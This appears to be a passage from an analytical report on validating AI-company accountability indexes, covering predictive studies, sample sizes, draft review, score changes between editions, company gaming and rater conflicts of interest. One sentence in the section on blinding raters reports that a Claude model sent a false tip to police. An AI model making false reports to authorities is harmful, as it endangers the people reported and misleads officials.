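The AI Safety Index's reviewers already use four sets of benchmarks, including one from the Center for AI Safety, when they grade Current Harms. A correlation between the total score and those same benchmarks would therefore be very little evidence that the score tracks conduct.

### Predicting how companies will respond

The best test is to score companies first and then see how they respond to later harm. If the scores measure accountability, companies with high scores should disclose incidents more fully, investigate them better and compensate more people. No study appears to have tested an index of AI companies this way. The pollution study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel is the nearest precedent.

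A score can predict later conduct only if the differences between companies last for a while. Among the six companies covered by all three editions of the Transparency Index, the ranking largely reversed between 2023 and 2025. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Meta and OpenAI went from the top two to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top. The rank correlation between the two editions is −0.66 for the six companies, so using the first to predict the third would have been less accurate than guessing at random.

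Six companies are too few to show that rankings usually reverse, and the team changed most of the indicators in between. Disclosure may also change faster than how a company handles claims. Still, the result suggests that a study should compare scores with incidents from the following year or two rather than five.

A predictive study might work like this:

1. The builders finish scoring, publish the scores and set out in advance which results would count as success or failure.
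2. For the next two years, a second team collects serious incidents involving every scored company. It uses court records, regulators' files and news reports as well as companies' own announcements.
3. The team prepares a file on each incident, covering everything the company did in the 180 days after the harm became public. It removes the names of the company and its products.
4. Two raters who don't know the scores use anchored scales to rate each response on disclosure, investigation, correction and remedy.
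5. An analyst compares each company's average rating with its original score, allowing for the severity of the harm, the type of product, the size of the company and any legal duty to report.

The second step matters because companies control much of the evidence. If the team took incidents only from companies' announcements, the study would miss the incidents that secretive companies chose not to disclose.

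Hiding the scores from the raters keeps them from treating a favourite company gently. Some raters will still recognise famous cases, so the team should ask them to guess the company and then repeat the analysis without the files they identified. For example, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police after the institute's June deadline, and Anthropic's response earned a 3 for disclosure on the invented scale. Anyone who rates that response now is likely to know that Anthropic came first in the index, so the 3 can't count as a blind confirmation of Anthropic's grade.

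The adjustments in the last step also need care because large companies can afford both good paperwork and good lawyers, so an index might appear to predict conduct when it only measures size. The analyst should check whether the scores predict responses better than a simple forecast based on size, sector and past record. KLD's ratings did not outperform the public data, but an index that takes a year to build should do so.

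The analyst should also compare each subdimension with the matching response. In the invented example, Company A scores 70 overall and 0 on remedy, while Company B scores 61 overall and 3 on remedy. If B later compensated injured people and A did not, the remedy scores would have ranked the two companies correctly, and the totals would have ranked them in the wrong order. An analyst who looked only at totals might reject a good remedy scale.

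### Why nine companies are too few

The number of companies needed depends on how strongly the scores predict conduct. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the standard approximation is:

n ≈ (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires 29 companies, and detecting one of 0.3 requires 85. Since KLD's concerns predicted pollution only slightly, index builders should plan for the weaker correlation.

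A study of nine companies, the number in the AI Safety Index, can reliably detect a correlation between score and conduct only if it is at least 0.82, which would be extraordinary for a prediction about human organisations. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would detect it about 27 percent of the time. If the study found a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval would run from −0.25 to 0.87, so the builders could not tell whether their index predicted conduct well, badly or in the wrong direction.

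Following more incidents at each company doesn't solve this. It makes each company's average more accurate, but the study still has only nine averages to compare. In fact, spreading the same effort over more companies is better value. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.5, scores with a reliability of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.3 between the quality of a company's responses to any two incidents:

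| Incidents per company | Companies needed | Incidents to rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 129 |
| 2 | 83 | 166 |
| 5 | 56 | 280 |

The first row needs so many companies because ratings of a single incident are a noisy measure of a company's habits. It still needs fewer than half as many incident files as the last row. The assumptions are guesses that a pilot study could replace with measured values.

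Finding 83 suitable companies would be hard but perhaps possible. The American crash-reporting order covers 106 vehicle manufacturers and operators, and many large companies now sell or use AI products that could harm someone. But most known incidents involve a few famous firms, and a company with no known incidents has no responses to rate. Leaving such companies out could distort the result, because some are safe and others are good at hiding harm. The study should report how many companies it left out and their scores.

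A correlation is also harder to interpret when the sample mixes carmakers, chatbot developers and retailers. Carmakers might have both higher scores and better responses because regulators have watched them for longer. Comparing companies only within each industry would address this, but the study would then need enough companies in every industry.

Builders who can't wait two years could test the index on past incidents. They would score documents that companies had published by the end of 2023, then compare the scores with incidents from 2024 to 2026. Companies couldn't have written those documents to please the new index. But knowing what happened next could bias the raters. Someone scoring an AI company's old safety promises probably knows which scandals followed, and a language model may have read about them in its training data. This test could quickly show that an index predicts nothing,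 but a good result would still need to be confirmed on incidents that came to light after the scoring.

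## Publishing scores, and what companies do in response

Before publishing an index, its builders should show each company its draft scores and decide how to present the results. After publication, they have to correct mistakes and explain changes between editions. Companies may respond by improving their conduct, learning which documents earn points, or refusing to cooperate further.

### Checking drafts with companies

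For the 2023 Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues sent each company its 100 draft scores, with a source and a reason for each, and gave it two working weeks to object in private. Companies could cite only information that had been public by September 15, 2023. Eight companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. Many objections came from misunderstandings, so the team tightened its definitions.

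In 2025, the same stage raised scores by 9.71 points on average. Wan and colleagues report that companies corrected, clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each. By then, companies could get credit for new information they published during the review. The 1.25-point increase in 2023 therefore mostly reflects corrected errors, while the 9.71-point increase also reflects information that companies released to raise their scores.

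An index could separate corrections from new evidence by having companies respond in two rounds. In the first, they would correct mistakes using evidence from before a fixed date. In the second, they could add new evidence, and the publisher would report the points gained from it separately. This would add several weeks to the work.

Companies rarely object when they receive points they don't deserve, so a harm-accountability index could also invite regulators and lawyers for injured people to check the drafts. Lawyers who are suing a company aren't neutral either, so everyone should have to support their objections with documents.

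The Future of Life Institute doesn't describe a step where companies can contest draft grades. It surveys them before grading and provides an email address for corrections. A formal review would be difficult with its current method, because a company that gets a C for a whole domain can't point to an anchor that it has met.

### The form of the result

| Form (invented example) | Company A's result | Main weakness |
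|---|---|---|
| Number | 70 out of 100 | Looks more precise than it is |
| Letter | C, if a C runs from 65 to 74 | A tiny change can cross a boundary |
| Band | Upper group, with Company B | Hides differences within the group |
| Profile | 4, 4, 3, 0, 4 | Too long for a headline |

The publisher should present the profile first, since only it shows Company A's zero for remedy. The total can follow, with its rank interval of first to third place. Journalists will still want a one-line summary, so the publisher should supply a good one, such as "Company A reports its accidents fully but offers nothing to the people it injures."

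### Corrections and version numbers

Even careful publishers make mistakes. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 46 and Meta's as 31, but one passage gives them as 43 and 28. A publisher should name one file as the official record of the scores and keep a dated list of corrections, with the old value and the reason for each change. It should also leave old editions online, as the Future of Life Institute does.

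Version numbers can show readers when two editions aren't comparable. Bommasani and colleagues called the 2023 Transparency Index version 1.0 and the 2024 edition version 1.1 because both used the same 100 indicators. The 2025 edition kept only nine of those indicators unchanged, so by the same logic it should have been version 2.0. It is known only by its year, so readers can easily miss that it isn't comparable with the earlier editions.

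### Did OpenAI get worse?

OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's scores for the eight companies in both editions.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Both times |
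| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | Neither time |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Neither time |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, less than half as much as Google DeepMind's, but only OpenAI crossed a letter-grade boundary. The average fall was 0.16, so OpenAI did slightly better than most of the others.

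The 0.03 drop does not reliably indicate any change in conduct. If seven reviewers graded all six domains, lowering four of the 42 grades by a third of a letter would be enough to cause it. It could also have happened because two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

The two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, probably weren't the cause, because both are in Current Harms, where OpenAI's grade rose from a C- to a C. Its grade fell most in Risk Assessment, from a B to a C+, even though the institute now ranks it first in that domain. Anthropic's grade there fell by the same amount. Both companies may have become worse at testing for risks, but the reviewers may also have become stricter. For this edition, the institute gave the reviewers summaries of American state laws and asked companies more about their ties to outside evaluators.

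xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in the same way, but part of it may come from missing evidence. About three quarters of the drop in its letter grades, converted to numbers, came from Governance and Accountability and from Information Sharing. The survey supplies much of the evidence on whistleblowing for the first of these, and xAI didn't return it in 2026.

The institute could find out how much the reviewers' standards and the companies had each changed by having the six returning reviewers regrade the 2025 evidence alongside the new evidence. If they now gave OpenAI's old evidence 2.20 instead of 2.31, their standards would have tightened by 0.11, and OpenAI would have improved by 0.08. Regrading would take more of the reviewers' time, and they might remember their old grades.

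### Did companies become less transparent?

The Transparency Index's average fell from 58 to about 41 between 2024 and 2025. A comparison of the published scores shows that most of the drop occurred because the team scored a different set of companies.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
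| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The five companies that left the index had averaged 63 points in 2024, while the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22 in 2025. This turnover accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point drop in the average score. The other 6 come from companies scored in both years, and two thirds of that is due to Mistral, whose own score fell by 37 points. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

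The last group's average combines gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost an average of 12. Most of the companies that can be compared scored lower, but "transparency fell by 17 points" is not a fair summary.

Even the 6-point fall doesn't reflect only company conduct, because the rewritten indicators were stricter in some places and more lenient in others. Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers on the nine unchanged indicators and found some clear cases of companies disclosing less. But nine indicators are too few to establish a reliable trend, since one lost point lowers a company's score on them by 11 percent of the maximum.

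Scoring the same year with both sets of indicators would settle the matter:

published change = (new year, old indicators − old year, old indicators) + (new year, new indicators − new year, old indicators)

The first bracket is the change in the company's results, and the second is the effect of rewriting the index. Suppose the invented Company B falls from 61 to 55 after a rewrite, but would have scored 64 on the old indicators. Its results improved by 3 points, but the rewrite lowered its score by 9.

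Index builders have to plan in advance to score companies on both the old and new indicators, because companies won't have answered questions that nobody asked. Asking both sets in one year makes the questionnaire longer, which might put off more companies. A compromise that adds fewer questions is to keep about a third of the indicators fixed for several years and report them separately, though some of those will become outdated.

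### What companies have changed

The 2024 Transparency Index provides the best evidence that an index can get companies to publish more. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs published its first model card for its main model, Jurassic-2, and both AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models.

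It is less clear that being scored had a lasting effect. The eight companies that the team had also scored in 2023 averaged about 58 points in 2024, as did the six newcomers. If a poor score in 2023 had been the main reason for improvement, the returning companies would probably have scored higher than the newcomers. Taking part in the process seems to have mattered more, although the newcomers had volunteered and could read the 2023 indicators beforehand.

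Some companies later disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens (small units of text) to train its model, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Wan and colleagues report that neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used, but not the number. The 2025 answers covered newer models, so the companies had stopped disclosing these facts but had not necessarily deleted the old disclosures. Index publishers who want lasting disclosure therefore have to keep requesting it.

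Ranking Digital Rights runs an older index, whose 2018 edition covered 26 technology and telecommunications companies. A 2022 study of that edition by Kogen, summarised by Bommasani and colleagues, drew on the group's internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. It concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and that social movements could use such indexes as a resource. The companies that agreed to interviews may be the ones that take the index most seriously, so the other 15 could have been less affected.

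Both indexes score disclosure, so their effect on how companies treat injured people is unknown. An audit of face recognition systems, described in the same paper, is better evidence that public comparisons can change a product. In 2017, researchers found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A year later, the three companies had reduced the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had gaps like those found in 2017. This difference makes it more likely that the audit caused the improvement, though only five companies were compared.

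Publishers can also track whether companies follow their advice. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". This is one of the few recommendations in any index that directly concerns people who say they have been harmed. The institute left it out of its summer recommendations to OpenAI and didn't mention there whether the company had changed its approach. Publishers should reprint the old recommendations in each new edition and record what each company did about them.

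### How companies could game the score

A company can respond to an index without gaming it. The Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the institute's survey. Meta did so in 2026, and its grade for Information Sharing rose from a D- to a D+. A company games an index when it raises its score without making anyone safer or helping anyone it has harmed.

The easiest way for a company to raise its score is to write documents. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave four companies with no safety framework some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". A harm-accountability index could give a written policy at most 1 point out of 4 and award the rest only for evidence that the company uses the policy, such as the number of claims it has decided. A new company with a good policy and no accidents would then get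 a low score, so the index would need a "not yet tested" label.

A company can also have a good policy and ignore it. The institute's reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising it. To test whether a company follows its own rules on remedy, an auditor could check a random sample of closed claims. If the company breaks those rules in 10 percent of cases, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.9³⁰). These audits are expensive, need the company's cooperation and expose injured people's private records, so the auditor would have to get those people's consent or remove identifying details.

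Hiding incidents is the most harmful form of gaming because it also prevents other people from learning about the danger. Suppose an index deducts 2 points for an admitted incident, and a hidden one has a one in four chance of being discovered. A company can then expect to lose more points by hiding the incident only if the penalty for concealment is more than 8 points (2 / 0.25). The index should therefore deduct nothing for the admission itself and a lot for concealment, even if this means reopening old editions and leaving published scores open to revision.

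A second, independent search can estimate how much a company is hiding. If a company admits 12 serious incidents, and a team searching court and police records finds 10, including 6 on the company's list, then the company has admitted 60 percent of the incidents the team found. If that share holds for all its incidents, the true total is about 20 (12 / 0.6), and about four are still unknown outside the company. The estimate will usually be too low, because famous incidents tend to appear on both lists. It also requires enough incidents to be meaningful and a search that doesn't start from the company's own announcements.

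### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and also grades AI companies, with the stated aim of putting pressure on their reputations. This doesn't make the grades wrong. Campaigners have a reason to do slow work that few others will pay for, and the institute publishes its evidence and leaves the grading to outside experts. But it chooses the experts, the evidence they see and the indicators, some of which concern its own survey and superintelligence statement.

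The experts have their own views. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and one of the index's indicators covers how companies engage with such regulation. Excluding everyone with a public position would remove many of the people who know the subject best. If campaigners are stricter with all companies equally, the ranking won't change, but a headline such as "no company scored above a C+" depends heavily on how strict they are. An independent body, such as a national academy, could appoint some of the reviewers, but that would slow the index down, and people might still disagree about who is neutral.

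Funding, by contrast, can make scorers more lenient. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centres that house the Transparency Index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and say that these did not affect the scores. Google got only 41 points, but IBM came first with 95, which might look suspicious. The team published the companies' reports, so readers can check the disclosures behind IBM's points. A harm-accountability index would be safer if it refused money from any company it scores, although it would then depend on foundations, governments or investors, who also have interests.

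Raters may also hope to work for the companies they score. When Kevin Klyman of the Transparency Index team joined Google, a colleague independently reviewed his contributions, and he took no further part in the project. Nothing suggests that the move affected Google's score. But a conflict of interest can begin when a rater first discusses a job, well before the starting date. Raters should therefore stop scoring a company as soon as such talks begin, and two raters with no ties to the company should rescore it. A long ban on joining scored companies would be stricter, but it could drive away junior researchers on short contracts, who may have few other employers to choose from.
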